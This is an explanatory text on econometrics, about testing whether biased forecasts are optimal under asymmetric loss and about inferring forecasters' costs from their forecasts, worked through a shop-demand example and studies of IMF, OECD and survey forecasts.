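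Van Eijk and Ghosh combine analysts' forecasts of company revenue. They estimate the asymmetry of the errors along with the weights, which makes the combined forecast an estimate of the mode, the most likely outcome. With asymmetric Laplace errors, this forecast predicted the sign of revenue surprises better than a combination that targeted the mean, and it beat the simple average of the analysts more often. They also recommend the mode to users with asymmetric losses, but this advice is doubtful for someone who knows their costs, because the method estimates the asymmetry from the data. The shop's 3-to-1 ratio comes from its prices, and the mode of its normally distributed demand is 100 however much a shortage costs.

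*Modeling the distribution of key economic indicators in a data-rich environment* (2025) reports that pooling information across quantiles improved estimates of the conditional mean. Adding macroeconomic predictors through methods that select variables or allow for nonlinear effects also improved the forecasts, mainly in the lower and middle parts of the distribution. A forecaster with the shop's costs needs an upper quantile, and so would probably have gained less from those predictors.

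## How can one tell whether a biased forecast is optimal?

A shop that orders 106.7 units when mean demand is 100 has stock left over in three weeks out of four. Its forecast errors average -6.7, and an auditor who sees only the forecasts and the sales may conclude that the forecaster is repeating a mistake. The forecaster can reply that shortages cost more than surpluses, but a careless forecaster could say the same, so the auditor needs to know which error patterns unequal costs can explain.

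### What squared error implies

Under squared error the optimal forecast is the conditional mean. Three properties of the errors follow, and most tests of forecasts look for them:

- The errors average zero.
- Errors of forecasts made h periods ahead are uncorrelated with errors h or more periods earlier.
- The variance of the errors does not fall as the horizon h grows, provided the process is stationary, meaning that its behaviour does not change over time.

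The second property allows some correlation because forecasts for more than one period ahead overlap. In the earlier shop example, mean demand is 40 plus 0.6 times last week's demand, and the error variance rises from 100 one week ahead to 136 two weeks ahead. The errors of consecutive two-week-ahead forecasts share one weekly surprise, so their correlation is 60/136, or 0.44. Errors two weeks apart share no weekly surprise and are uncorrelated.

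The forecasts themselves should vary less at longer horizons, because the forecaster knows less. In this example, their variance falls from 56 to 20. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2012) turns such restrictions into tests, some of which need no data on the outcome.

The most common single test is a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969. It relates past outcomes to the forecasts of them:

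y = α + βf + ε

If f is the conditional mean, α is 0 and β is 1. This is because subtracting f from both sides leaves the forecast error on the left, and that error should have mean zero and no relation to the forecast. A slope below 1 means the forecasts move too much, so when the forecast is for unusually high demand, actual demand tends to be less unusual.

A forecast can pass this test without being optimal. Suppose the shop's forecaster reissues each two-week forecast as the next one-week forecast. The regression still gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, because the old forecast is the correct mean given the old information. But consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.44, which shows that the forecast is not optimal, because the errors of an optimal one-week forecast should be uncorrelated.

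If a forecaster with the shop's 3-to-1 costs always adds 6.7 units to the mean, the regression gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of -6.7. Judged by squared error, only the intercept is wrong. In other cases, unequal costs can make the other properties fail too.

### An optimal forecast that fails every test

Timmermann and Patton (2004) showed in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts* that an optimal forecast can lack all the standard properties when the loss is asymmetric and the process is nonlinear. They published the full article as Patton and Timmermann (2007), *Properties of optimal forecasts under asymmetric loss and nonlinearity*. Their example combines linex loss with a process that switches randomly between a calm and a turbulent state.

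In Patton and Timmermann's 2005 version, lambda is 1 and the outcome is normally distributed with mean zero in each state. Its standard deviation is 0.5 in the calm state and 2 in the turbulent one. The calm state persists from one period to the next with probability 0.95, and the turbulent state with probability 0.90. They chose values similar to those researchers often find in financial data.

If demand is counted in tens of units, this is almost the same as the shop's festival example. The standard deviations become 5 and 20, lambda becomes 0.1, and mean demand can stay at 100. The difference is that turbulent periods now start by chance and last ten weeks on average, while calm ones last twenty, so two-thirds of all weeks are calm.

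Suppose the forecaster can see which state the current week is in. After a calm week, next week's demand has a standard deviation of 5 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05. The linex formula gives the shift

s = log[0.95 exp(0.125) + 0.05 exp(2)] / 0.1 = 3.7

After a turbulent week, the weights are 0.10 and 0.90, and the shift is 19.1. Repeating the calculation for longer horizons, and averaging over calm and turbulent weeks, gives the following table.

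| Weeks ahead | Shift after a calm week | Shift after a turbulent week | Mean error | Error variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 19.1 | -8.8 | 203 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 18.3 | -9.7 | 187 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 16.2 | -10.9 | 164 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 14.0 | -11.5 | 153 | 1.15 |
| Very many | 11.7 | 11.7 | -11.7 | 150 | 1.17 |

The average error is not zero at any horizon. At the one-week horizon, consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.22, because the forecast is far above the mean throughout a turbulent spell and only slightly above it throughout a calm one. So the auditor could predict part of next week's error from this week's.

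The error variance falls from 203 to 150 as the horizon lengthens. Demand has a variance of 150 at every horizon because its mean is constant. The rest of the error variance comes from changes in the shift, which shrink as the current state becomes less informative about the week being forecast.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is even more misleading. The forecast rises and falls while mean demand stays at 100, so the regression has a slope of 0 and an intercept of 100. An auditor who assumed squared-error loss would conclude that the forecasts contain no information and advise the shop to replace them with a constant. Following that advice would raise the shop's expected linex loss one week ahead from 0.88 to 2.22.

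### The generalised forecast error

The last column of the table behaves as one would hope: expected loss rises with the horizon. This suggests looking at losses instead of errors. Granger's 1999 outline introduced the quantity needed, the generalised forecast error, which is the slope of the loss at the realised error:

psi = C'(y - f)

Under squared error, psi is 2e, twice the ordinary error. Under linex loss, it is lambda[exp(lambda e) - 1]. Patton and Timmermann define psi as the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast. This reverses the sign when the loss depends only on the error, but it also covers losses that depend on more than the error.

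The first-order condition used to find an optimal forecast can also be used to check one. If the forecast is optimal, the conditional mean of psi is zero. If the mean were positive in some recognisable kind of week, such as weeks after a holiday, a slightly higher forecast in those weeks would have cost less. If it were negative, a slightly lower forecast would have cost less.

The proof assumes that the optimum is not at the edge of the permitted range, that the loss is smooth except at points of probability zero, and that the derivative and the expectation can be exchanged. It makes no assumption about how the outcome's distribution changes over time.

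Now let z be anything the forecaster knew when making the forecast. Averaging first over the outcomes that were still possible, and then over past situations, gives

E[psi × z] = E[z × E(psi given what was known)] = 0

So psi is uncorrelated with every such z, including earlier generalised errors, if their outcomes were already known. If the auditor knows the loss function, the test is a regression:

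psi = α + βz + u

Both α and β should be zero. In the switching example, the plain error averages -3.7 after calm weeks and -19.1 after turbulent ones, but exp(lambda e) averages exactly 1 after both, so psi averages 0. Patton and Timmermann note that one can test several horizons together, even if the forecaster has a different loss at each.

They also prove that, for a stationary process, the expected loss of an optimal forecast never falls as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster with new information can always reissue last week's forecast for the same date, so an optimal new forecast cannot do worse on average. The result holds only for the average over all situations. After a turbulent week, for example, the expected linex loss is 1.91 for the next week and 1.83 for the one after, because the turbulence may have ended by then.

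The regression can detect only relations with the z's included in it, and a straight line will miss a relation that rises and then falls. More complicated tests can detect every departure in large samples. Linex loss adds another problem because psi grows exponentially with the size of a shortage. If a manager always forecasts 100 in the switching example, the average of exp(lambda e) is 3.2 instead of 1, a large departure. But weeks with a shortage above 30 units, about 2 per cent of all weeks, account for more than half of that average, and a year of data may contain none of them.

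### Checking forecasts under lin-lin loss

Lin-lin loss avoids this problem because psi takes only two values: a when the forecast was too low and -b when it was too high. By the quantile rule, the conditional mean of psi is zero exactly when, given what the forecaster knew, the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast is a/(a + b). The auditor can therefore ignore the size of the errors. Let I equal 1 in weeks when demand was at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. The auditor regresses I on a constant and z. If the forecasts are optimal, the constant should be a/(a + b), which is 0.75 for the shop, and the coefficient on z should be zero.

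The festival calendar shows why the second condition matters as much as the first. Every fifth week has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, and the best constant shift under 3-to-1 costs was 4.1 units. A shop that uses this shift has a surplus in 75 per cent of weeks overall, as it should, but the share is 79 per cent in quiet weeks and 58 per cent in festival weeks. The festival dates were known beforehand, so the forecast is not optimal, and the regression with a festival indicator as z can show this.

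The auditor needs more than four years of weekly data to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent level. Recording each error only as "too high" or "too low" makes the test robust, but it discards the size of the error.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression can be adapted to each loss by choosing α and β to minimise the forecaster's own loss instead of squared error. For lin-lin loss, this is quantile regression of the outcome on the forecast at level a/(a + b), and for quad-quad loss, it is asymmetric least squares at the same level. If the forecast is optimal, no straight-line adjustment can improve it, so the best coefficients are again α = 0 and β = 1.

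A forecaster can also use these coefficients to correct a bad forecast. When demand depends on its own past values and the forecaster reports the plain mean, quantile regression at level 0.75 gives an intercept of 6.7 and a slope of 1, so each forecast is 6.7 units too low. Now suppose the shop correctly forecasts 103.4 in weeks without a festival but forecasts 120 in festival weeks, when 113.5 would be best. The slope is then 0.61, so the forecasts should respond to the festival about three-fifths as strongly as they do.

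### Changing the probabilities instead of the error

The generalised error changes what one measures, but one can instead keep the ordinary error and change the probabilities. Patton and Timmermann set out this alternative in 2005 and discuss it again in *Generalized Forecast Errors, a Change of Measure, and Forecast Optimality* (2010). Analysts in finance do something similar when they raise the probabilities of outcomes that investors fear until a share's price equals its discounted expected value, as if nobody minded risk.

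Write p(e) for the density of the error given the forecaster's information. Give each error the weight C'(e)/e, and divide by the average weight so that the new density still integrates to 1:

p*(e) = [C'(e)/e] p(e) / E[C'(e)/e]

The weight is never negative, because C' has the same sign as e. Under squared error it is always 2, so p* equals p. For other losses, taking the mean of e under the new density cancels the e in the denominator:

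E*[e] = E[C'(e)] / E[C'(e)/e]

The numerator is the first-order condition, so an optimal forecast has a mean error of zero under the new probabilities, whatever the loss.

In the simplest case, quad-quad loss with weights of 3 on shortages and 1 on surpluses, the new density triples the relative probability of every shortage. At the shop's best forecast of 104.4, the chance of a shortage is 33 per cent under the true density and 60 per cent under the new one. The expected shortage equals the expected surplus under the new density. Under linex loss with lambda = 0.1, a shortage of 20 units gets about 7.4 times the weight of a surplus of 20.

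Patton and Timmermann show that the new probabilities also restore the other two squared-error properties: errors h or more periods apart are uncorrelated, and the error variance does not fall as the horizon grows. In the switching example, where the ordinary variance fell from 203 to 150, the reweighted variance rises from 268 one week ahead to 398 far ahead.

The method fails for absolute error because the weight C'(e)/e is 1 divided by the size of the error, which goes to infinity near zero. If the density of the error is positive around zero, the average weight is infinite and no new density exists. The method fails for the shop's lin-lin loss for the same reason. Under absolute error, no reweighting is needed if the outcome is always symmetric around its conditional mean, because its mean and median then coincide and the optimal errors already average zero.

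Even where the new density exists, an auditor has to know or estimate the loss and the density of the error, and the density may differ every week. The generalised error gives the same check with much less work, since E*[e] is zero only when E[C'(e)] is. The change of probabilities is more useful for understanding optimal bias. The forecaster behaves like someone with squared-error loss who overestimates the probability of the costly errors.

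### Tests that need no knowledge of the loss

Someone studying published forecasts usually can't ask what a shortage costs, as an auditor inside the firm could, and may not even know which family of loss functions to consider. *On the optimality of expert-adjusted forecasts* (2007), from the Dutch planning bureau CPB, describes a typical case, in which official institutions adjust their models' results with expert opinion and the overall loss function is therefore unknown. The bureau used a test that does not require knowing the loss function on ten variables for which it had both model-based and adjusted forecasts.

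*Testing forecast optimality under unknown loss* (Patton and Timmermann, 2007) tests whether a biased forecast is optimal by assuming less about the loss and more about the outcome.

Suppose first that only the conditional mean varies and that the loss depends only on the error. Granger's constant shift is then optimal at each horizon, so nothing the forecaster knew can help predict the error beyond its constant average. The auditor regresses e on a constant and z and tests whether z has any effect, leaving the constant unrestricted because it depends on the unknown loss. One-step errors should be serially uncorrelated around their mean. The error variance should not fall as the horizon lengthens, because a two-week surprise is the sum of the later one-week surprise and the first week's revision of the mean, which are uncorrelated.

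Patton and Timmermann applied this to the median inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1983 to 2003, a series in which they had found no sign of changing variance. The 84 quarterly errors averaged -0.35 percentage points, so the forecasts were too high on average. With a t-statistic of -4.73, this bias is unlikely to be due to chance, so the forecasts were not optimal under squared error. But the errors showed no significant serial correlation at any lag up to 12 quarters, as one would expect if a constant shift produced the bias.

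The second set of tests allows the spread to vary as well, but requires a homogeneous loss, such as lin-lin or quad-quad. The optimal forecast is then mu + k sigma, and dividing the error by sigma gives z - k, where z is now the outcome's standardised shock. This scaled error should have a constant mean, a variance of 1 and no relation to anything known beforehand. The auditor has to estimate sigma for each date, but not mu. If the mean is proportional to sigma, as it may be for financial returns, and the optimal forecast is not always zero, then the error divided by the forecast has a fixed distribution and the auditor doesn't need sigma either.

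The easiest test uses the fact that mu + k sigma is the same quantile of the predictive distribution at every date. The indicator I should therefore equal 1 with a constant probability, whatever was known beforehand. The auditor runs the same regression as for lin-lin loss but no longer checks the constant. The test requires neither sigma nor the loss function.

The variance of output growth clearly changed between 1968 and 2001. The 133 forecast errors from this period averaged 0.17 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 3.20, so the forecasts were too low on average and again not optimal under squared error. Patton and Timmermann scaled the errors using a fitted GARCH model and simulated 10,000 data sets to find how much correlation would arise by chance. The correlations of the scaled errors and of their squares were well within the range expected by chance, with p-values between 0.47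 and 0.85.

They also ran two versions of the quantile test on both series. One regressed I on the forecast, the last outcome and the last value of I, and gave p-values of 0.44 for inflation and 0.12 for output growth. The other tested only for dependence between consecutive values of I, and gave p-values of 0.79 and 0.98. None of these results rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were optimal for some asymmetric loss.

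However, a test on a sample of this size can miss large mistakes. Inflation was at or below the forecast in about two-thirds of the 84 quarters. If the auditor divides the quarters into two equal groups by something the forecasters knew, the share of over-predictions would have to differ between the groups by nearly 30 percentage points for a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

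### The price of not knowing the loss

When such a test rejects, the forecaster may not be to blame. The process may not satisfy the assumption, or the auditor may have scaled the errors with the wrong variance model. In the switching example, the optimal linex forecast is the 0.76 quantile after a calm week and the 0.85 quantile after a turbulent one. With enough data, the quantile test would reject this forecast even though it is optimal. Linex loss is not homogeneous, and the shape of next week's distribution depends on the current state. Patton and Timmermann show that once the shape varies, even a homogeneous loss no longer guarantees a fixed quantile or uncorrelated scaled errors. A researcher can look for changes in shape in the data, but cannot check assumptions about an unknown loss this way. Lin-lin loss is an exception because its optimal forecast is a fixed quantile for every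 process.

A forecast that no sensible user would want can also pass the tests. If someone at the shop mixes up the two costs and always orders 93.3, the order is 13.5 units too low every week, but it still passes because it is a fixed quantile.

A forecaster who added 50 units to every forecast would also pass the tests. With a standard deviation of 10, a forecast of 150 is optimal under lin-lin loss only if a missing unit costs about 3.5 million times as much as a surplus one, which is implausible. The tests show only whether some loss function could justify the forecasts, so before calling a bias reasonable, a researcher must also work out which costs it implies.

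## Can a forecaster's costs be inferred from the forecasts?

Suppose the shop keeps its costs private, but a researcher sees that demand is at or below its order in three weeks out of four. If the shop has lin-lin loss and orders the best quantity, the researcher can reverse the quantile rule and conclude that a missing unit costs the shop three times as much as a surplus one. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) developed this idea into an estimator and a test in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. With their method, researchers start from a family of loss functions and ask which member, if any, would make the forecasts rational, whereas they usually fix one loss function and test whether the forecasts are rational under it.

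### Estimating the asymmetry

The family has two parameters, an exponent p and an asymmetry alpha between 0 and 1:

L(e) = alpha |e|^p when e is positive, and (1 - alpha)|e|^p when e is zero or negative.

This is lin-lin loss when p = 1 and quad-quad loss when p = 2. With alpha = 0.5, quad-quad loss is squared error. The shop's 3-to-1 costs correspond to alpha = 0.75. The researcher chooses p and estimates alpha.

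Let I equal 1 when the error is negative and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss, which is the generalised forecast error, is then proportional to (alpha - I)|e|^(p-1). If the forecast is optimal, this has mean zero and is uncorrelated with any variable v that the forecaster knew:

E[v(alpha - I)|e|^(p-1)] = 0

The forecaster knows alpha and chooses the forecast that satisfies this condition. The researcher knows the forecast and solves the same condition for alpha. Replacing the expectation with a sum over past errors gives

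alpha = (sum of vI|e|^(p-1)) / (sum of v|e|^(p-1))

In the simplest case, v is the constant 1. Under lin-lin loss, alpha is then the share of errors that are negative. Under quad-quad loss, it is the total size of the negative errors divided by the total size of all errors.

For example, take the six errors 2, 1, 3, -1, 1 and -2. Two of them are negative, so the lin-lin estimate is 2/6, or 0.33. The absolute values of the negative errors sum to 3, and those of all six errors sum to 10, so the quad-quad estimate is 3/10. Both estimates are below 0.5, which suggests that over-prediction costs this forecaster more than under-prediction. But the standard errors are about 0.19 and 0.20, so six errors are too few to rule out symmetric costs.

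The researcher does not need to know the forecaster's model. A rational forecaster uses all helpful information, so any variable that was public at the time can serve as v. The forecaster's estimation errors do not affect the standard error of alpha in large samples. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) explain in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* that this is because the forecaster and the researcher are solving the same first-order condition.

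### Why the test needs several instruments

Econometricians call each v an instrument. If the constant is the only instrument, the researcher has one equation and one unknown, alpha. Some value of alpha then perfectly fits any set that includes both positive and negative errors, so the researcher cannot reject rationality.

A second instrument gives a second estimate of alpha. Suppose the first three errors (2, 1 and 3) came from weeks after a holiday, and the other three (-1, 1 and -2) from ordinary weeks. The lin-lin estimates are 0 for the holiday weeks and 2/3 for the ordinary ones. A forecaster whose costs don't change has only one alpha, so a difference too large to be chance is evidence against rationality. Here chance is a good explanation, because two negative errors placed at random among the six would fall in the same group with probability 0.4.

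With d instruments, the researcher chooses the alpha that brings all d conditions as close to zero as possible, giving less weight to the noisier ones. The J statistic measures how far from zero they remain:

J = (1/T) g' S⁻¹ g

Here T is the number of forecasts, g contains the sum of v(alpha - I)|e|^(p-1) for each instrument, and S is an estimate of the covariance matrix of these terms. If the forecasts are rational, J approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d - 1 degrees of freedom in large samples. Estimating alpha uses up one degree of freedom.

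The shop described earlier adds 4.1 units to mean demand every week, although the standard deviation of demand is 5 in quiet weeks and 20 in festival weeks. In 200 weeks it might have surpluses in 126 of 160 quiet weeks and 23 of 40 festival weeks. With a constant as the only instrument, the estimated lin-lin alpha is 149/200, or 0.745, which is consistent with a rational shop with 3-to-1 costs. Adding a festival indicator as a second instrument gives J = 5.6, above the 5 per cent critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects the hypothesis that a single cost ratio explains both shares of surpluses.

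### Budget forecasts for the G7

Elliott and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They chose these forecasts because political pressure may make one kind of error more awkward than the other. In the 2002 version, the IMF data covered all G7 countries from 1976 to 1995, and the OECD data covered France, Germany, Italy and the UK. Each institution forecast the current year's budget in May and the next year's in October. Each series had only 18 to 21 forecasts.

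The data record budgets as surpluses in per cent of GDP, so a positive error means that the deficit was smaller than forecast. For Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, 15 or 17 of the IMF's 20 current-year errors were positive. Under lin-lin loss, that makes alpha about 0.25 or 0.15. Forecasting too small a deficit would then cost the IMF three to six times as much as forecasting one too large. Canada was the exception, with an alpha of 0.65.

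Elliott and colleagues rejected symmetric lin-lin loss for those four countries in the current-year forecasts, and for Japan, the UK and the US in the year-ahead forecasts. In the OECD's forecasts, they rejected it for Germany and Italy in the current year and only for Germany a year ahead. The estimated cost ratios are very imprecise. With 20 forecasts and an estimate of 0.25, a 95 per cent confidence interval for alpha runs from about 0.06 to 0.44, which corresponds to a cost ratio between 16 and 1.3.

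They then tested rationality, using four sets of instruments built from a constant, the last forecast error and the last budget balance. Under lin-lin loss with alpha fixed at 0.5, they rejected rationality at the 5 per cent level in 36 of the 88 tests. When alpha was estimated instead, the constant alone allowed no test, and they did so in only seven of the remaining 66. All seven were for forecasts a year ahead, and the evidence against rationality came from the IMF's forecasts for the UK, the US and France. Under quad-quad loss, estimating alpha reduced the rejections from 40 to seven, concentrated in forecasts for the UK and France.

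Artis and Marcellino had analysed the same data in 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion, rejecting efficiency for the IMF's forecasts of five countries. They first estimated the asymmetry of a quad-quad loss, then treated that estimate as exact when testing the errors. Elliott and colleagues object that this ignores the estimate's uncertainty, which the J-test allows for and which matters with about 20 observations.

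### What the standard tests leave out

The same three economists examined the standard tests more closely in a second study, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, which they published in 2008. A standard efficiency test regresses the error on variables that the forecaster knew, and rationality under squared error requires every coefficient to be zero. Under quad-quad loss, the variable that should be unpredictable is instead

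e - (1 - 2 alpha)|e|

The weighted error is 2 alpha × e when e is positive and 2(1 - alpha) × e when e is negative. A researcher who uses e alone leaves out the term (1 - 2 alpha)|e|, where |e| is the size of the error. This causes an omitted-variable bias equal to (1 - 2 alpha) times the coefficients from regressing |e| on the same variables.

Suppose the shop has quad-quad loss with weights of 3 and 1, so that 1 - 2 alpha is -0.5. Its best forecast is 0.436 standard deviations above the mean. The errors average -2.2 in quiet weeks and -8.7 in festival weeks, so the standard regression gives a constant of -2.2 and a festival coefficient of -6.5. Both follow from the shop's loss. The average size of the error is 4.4 units in quiet weeks and 13.1 units more in festival weeks, and multiplying these two numbers by -0.5 gives the constant and the coefficient, up to rounding. An auditor who looked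 only at the regression would wrongly conclude that the shop misuses the festival calendar.

Elliott and colleagues recommend running the regression of |e| alongside any standard test, to see how sensitive the test's result is to the assumption of symmetry. In a regression with a constant, subtracting the mean of a variable changes only the constant. The other coefficients are biased when the variables help predict the size of the error, whatever their means. Elliott and colleagues are therefore mistaken to suggest that the bias in the constant spreads to the coefficient of any variable with a nonzero mean, and that subtracting the mean prevents this.

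The bias can also hide irrationality. If the manager of this shop ignored its unequal costs and always forecast the mean, the errors would average zero in both kinds of week and the standard test would not detect the mistake. For a sample of 100 forecasts, with the spread of the errors matched to survey data, Elliott and colleagues calculated that an inefficiency of 3.5 standard errors could be practically undetectable if the loss was asymmetric enough. Strong asymmetry could also give a rational forecaster a 90 per cent chance of failing the test.

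### The forecasts of 108 professionals

They then examined one-quarter-ahead forecasts of American nominal output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 2004. Of 512 participants, 108 had supplied at least 20 usable forecasts. Ninety of those 108 under-predicted growth on average, and the mean error across forecasters was 0.60 percentage points at an annual rate.

The next table shows how many of the 108 forecasters failed the test at the 5 per cent level under quad-quad loss. About five should fail by chance alone. Every set of instruments also includes a constant.

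| Instruments | Alpha fixed at 0.5 | Alpha free |
|---|---|---|
| Last error | 30 | 14 |
| Last two errors | 38 | 7 |
| Size of last error | 19 | 5 |
| Last change in growth | 24 | 3 |
| Forecast minus last outcome | 36 | 14 |
| Last error, last change in growth | 35 | 6 |
| Last error, last change in growth, forecast minus last outcome | 56 | 9 |

Allowing for asymmetry removes most of the rejections. Rejection rates are between 3 and 8 per cent with five of the seven sets, but 14 forecasters, or 13 per cent, are still rejected with the other two. For real output growth, the number of rejections fell from 13–30 to 2–10 out of 48 forecasters. These counts are based on early official growth figures. Using fully revised figures made little difference to the J-tests but raised the number of rejections in the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression from 10 to 29.

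A modest asymmetry was enough to explain the biases. With a constant as the only instrument, most of the estimated alphas lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, over-predicting growth counts one and a half times as much as under-predicting it. Elliott and colleagues compare this result with the equity premium puzzle in finance, where the historical returns on shares can be explained only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. An alpha near zero would have raised similar doubts about whether asymmetry was a plausible explanation for the biases.

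The individual estimates are weak evidence of how forecasters differ. With 20 roughly normal errors, an estimate of the quad-quad alpha has a standard error of about 0.14, so much of the spread between 0.3 and 0.5 could be chance. The count of 90 under-predictors out of 108 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters active in the same quarters faced the same surprises.

An estimated alpha below 0.5 can also arise when costs are equal. Survey respondents are not told whether to report the mean, the median or the mode. Suppose a forecaster with absolute-error loss, which is symmetric, reports 98.4, the median of the shop's skewed demand. A researcher who assumed quad-quad loss would estimate an alpha of 0.39.

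Elliott and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of costs in the Livingston survey, which records where forecasters work. They expected academics to have less reason for bias than economists who forecast for a particular firm. The alphas of the six academics were closer to 0.5 than those of the 12 industry and 15 bank economists. At the 10 per cent level, they rejected the joint hypothesis of rationality and symmetric loss for none of the academics, one of the industry economists and six of the bank economists. The pattern fits an explanation based on costs, but Elliott and colleagues call it indicative at best because the sample was small and some forecasters supplied as few as ten forecasts.

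They also warn that the tests probably have low power in samples of this size. A rejection rate near 5 per cent could mean that all the forecasters were rational, or that the test could hardly detect irrationality. In the earlier example with 84 quarters, the share of over-predictions had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points between two halves of the sample for the test to have a good chance of rejecting rationality. With 20 quarters, it would have to differ by nearly 60. The many rejections with alpha fixed at 0.5 show that the samples were large enough to reveal a persistent bias, which is much easier to detect than a misuse of information.

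### Does a free loss function excuse everything?

When alpha is free, some value of it can always explain a forecaster's average bias as a preference. But Elliott and colleagues argue that one alpha has to satisfy every condition at once, so asymmetric loss cannot account for arbitrary misuse of information. The shop that ignores the festival calendar fails because no single alpha satisfies all the conditions.

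But a forecaster who makes the same mistake every time can still pass the test. The shop that mixes up its unit costs and always orders 93.3 has an estimated lin-lin alpha of 0.25 with every instrument, and we could learn that its true alpha is 0.75 only from its prices.

The test can also reject a rational forecaster whose loss lies outside the assumed family. One example is a shop with linex loss, because its best quantile changes with the standard deviation. Naghi (2014), in *A Forecast Rationality Test that Allows for Loss Function Asymmetries*, simulated forecasters with linex loss and found that the J-test rejected them too often, especially when the asymmetry was strong. Those simulations held the variance constant, so the ideal shift was also constant and some alpha should have fitted it. The excess rejections therefore probably came from the forecasters' estimation errors, which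 no longer drop out when the forecaster and the researcher use different loss functions.

Naghi also showed that the J-test can miss nonlinear mistakes. In a second set of simulations, the outcome depended on a curved function of two predictors, but the forecaster fitted a straight line. The errors were related to a nonlinear function of what the forecaster knew, but the J-test used only a constant and one linear instrument. Naghi's alternative detected these mistakes more often. It checks whether the error is related to any function of the known variables, after subtracting its average.

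Naghi's alternative test does not specify a loss function, but it assumes that asymmetric loss makes the average error nonzero without making the error predictable. This assumption fails when the variance changes. Given enough data, the test would reject the forecasts of a shop that correctly adds more units in festival weeks.

### When the loss can be recovered at all

A larger sample does not help distinguish two loss functions that lead to the same forecasts. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, studied this problem under ideal conditions for the researcher, who sees an endless series of forecasts and knows the distribution behind each one. They assumed only that the loss is continuous and that a forecaster who is certain of the outcome will report it.

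Their simplest case is an outcome with two possible values. The council in the earlier example grits the roads when the probability of frost exceeds a threshold c, so its net saving from gritting before a frost is (1 - c)/c times the waste of gritting needlessly. If a researcher sees the council do nothing at a probability of 0.05 and grit at 0.4, c lies between these values and the ratio is between 1.5 and 19. To find the ratio exactly, the researcher would need to see decisions at probabilities arbitrarily close to c on both sides. A single series that could identify the ratio for any council would need probabilities throughout the range from 0 to 1.

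For outcomes with many values, the shape of the distribution has to vary as well. If every distribution is symmetric, squared error and absolute error give the same forecasts. Similarly, when the shop's demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, three different losses all lead to an order of 106.7. The table shows how the orders differ when demand is skewed, with a long upper tail but the same mean and standard deviation.

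| Loss | Order for normal demand | Order for skewed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-lin, 3 to 1 | 106.7 | 105.5 |
| Quad-quad, 5.5 to 1 | 106.7 | 107.4 |
| Linex, lambda = 0.135 | 106.7 | 113.3 |

A researcher who saw only weeks with normal demand and assumed quad-quad loss would therefore estimate an alpha of 0.85 for a shop whose true alpha is 0.75, and the J-test would not reveal the mistake. Lin-lin and quad-quad agree in the budget study, but both may fit because the data hardly distinguish them.

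Some loss functions cannot be told apart from the forecasts, however much the distributions vary. Lieli and Stinchcombe give an example in which the outcome is low, middle or high. One forecaster loses 1 by confusing low with middle, 2 by confusing middle with high, and 3 by confusing low with high. Another loses 3, 1 and 4 for the same errors. In both cases the third loss is the sum of the first two, so each loss function is absolute error on a scale with unevenly spaced outcomes, and both forecasters always report the median.

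Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that, outside a set of exceptions that is tiny in a precise mathematical sense, two continuous losses lead to different forecasts in some situation unless one is equivalent to a multiple of the other. The result assumes that forecasters choose among values that can occur. But the exceptions include lin-lin loss, the usual choice in applications, because it leads to the same forecasts as every generalised piecewise linear loss at the same quantile level.

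Lieli and colleagues returned to the budget forecasts to show why this matters. They conclude that the estimated alpha does not reveal the shape of the loss unless one trusts the lin-lin form. For example, if alpha = 0.25 and the loss is lin-lin in 3^x, where x is the budget balance, a balance one point better than forecast produces the same loss as one a point worse. Under ordinary lin-lin loss, the worse balance would produce three times as much loss as the better one. The transformed loss comes close to this 3-to-1 ratio only for very small errors. A researcher could defend the lin-lin form by arguing that the loss depends only on the error, but Lieli and colleagues note that researchers rarely make this argument in applications.

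If the forecaster knows things that the researcher does not, the researcher cannot reconstruct the forecast distributions. Lieli and Stinchcombe show how to still find a range of possible losses when the outcome can take only two values.

### Forecasts whose target is unknown or changes

So far alpha has been constant, but a forecaster's costs may change with circumstances. A shortage might cost the shop more in December, for instance, when disappointed customers can easily go elsewhere. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2020), in *Supplementary Material*, to an article on point forecasts with an unknown target, let the level of the quantile or expectile depend on a state variable known to the forecaster, such as the latest growth rate or the forecast itself. They estimate this relation from the same kind of conditions as before, with a function of the state in place of the constant alpha.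 One such function is

level = Phi(θ0 + θ1 × state)

where Phi, the standard normal cumulative probability, keeps the level between 0 and 1.

Some restriction of this kind is essential. If the outcome has a continuous distribution with positive density over its range, every forecast within that range is a quantile at some level, whether or not the forecaster is rational, so a level that could vary freely would fit any forecasts in that range. Estimating each parameter also uses up one of the conditions, so a researcher with two parameters needs at least three instruments to have a condition left to test.

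Changing costs are only one reason why the level may vary. Patton and Timmermann, for example, have interpreted the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts in this way. Schmidt and colleagues describe others that involve no asymmetric loss:

- The user may know something that the forecaster does not. Suppose that a supplier forecasts the shop's mean demand as 100, but the shop knows that a local event will add 5 units. With a standard deviation of 10 for what neither of them knows, the supplier's mean forecast is only the 0.31 quantile of demand as the shop sees it. In a week when the shop knows that demand will be 5 units lower, the same forecast is the 0.69 quantile.
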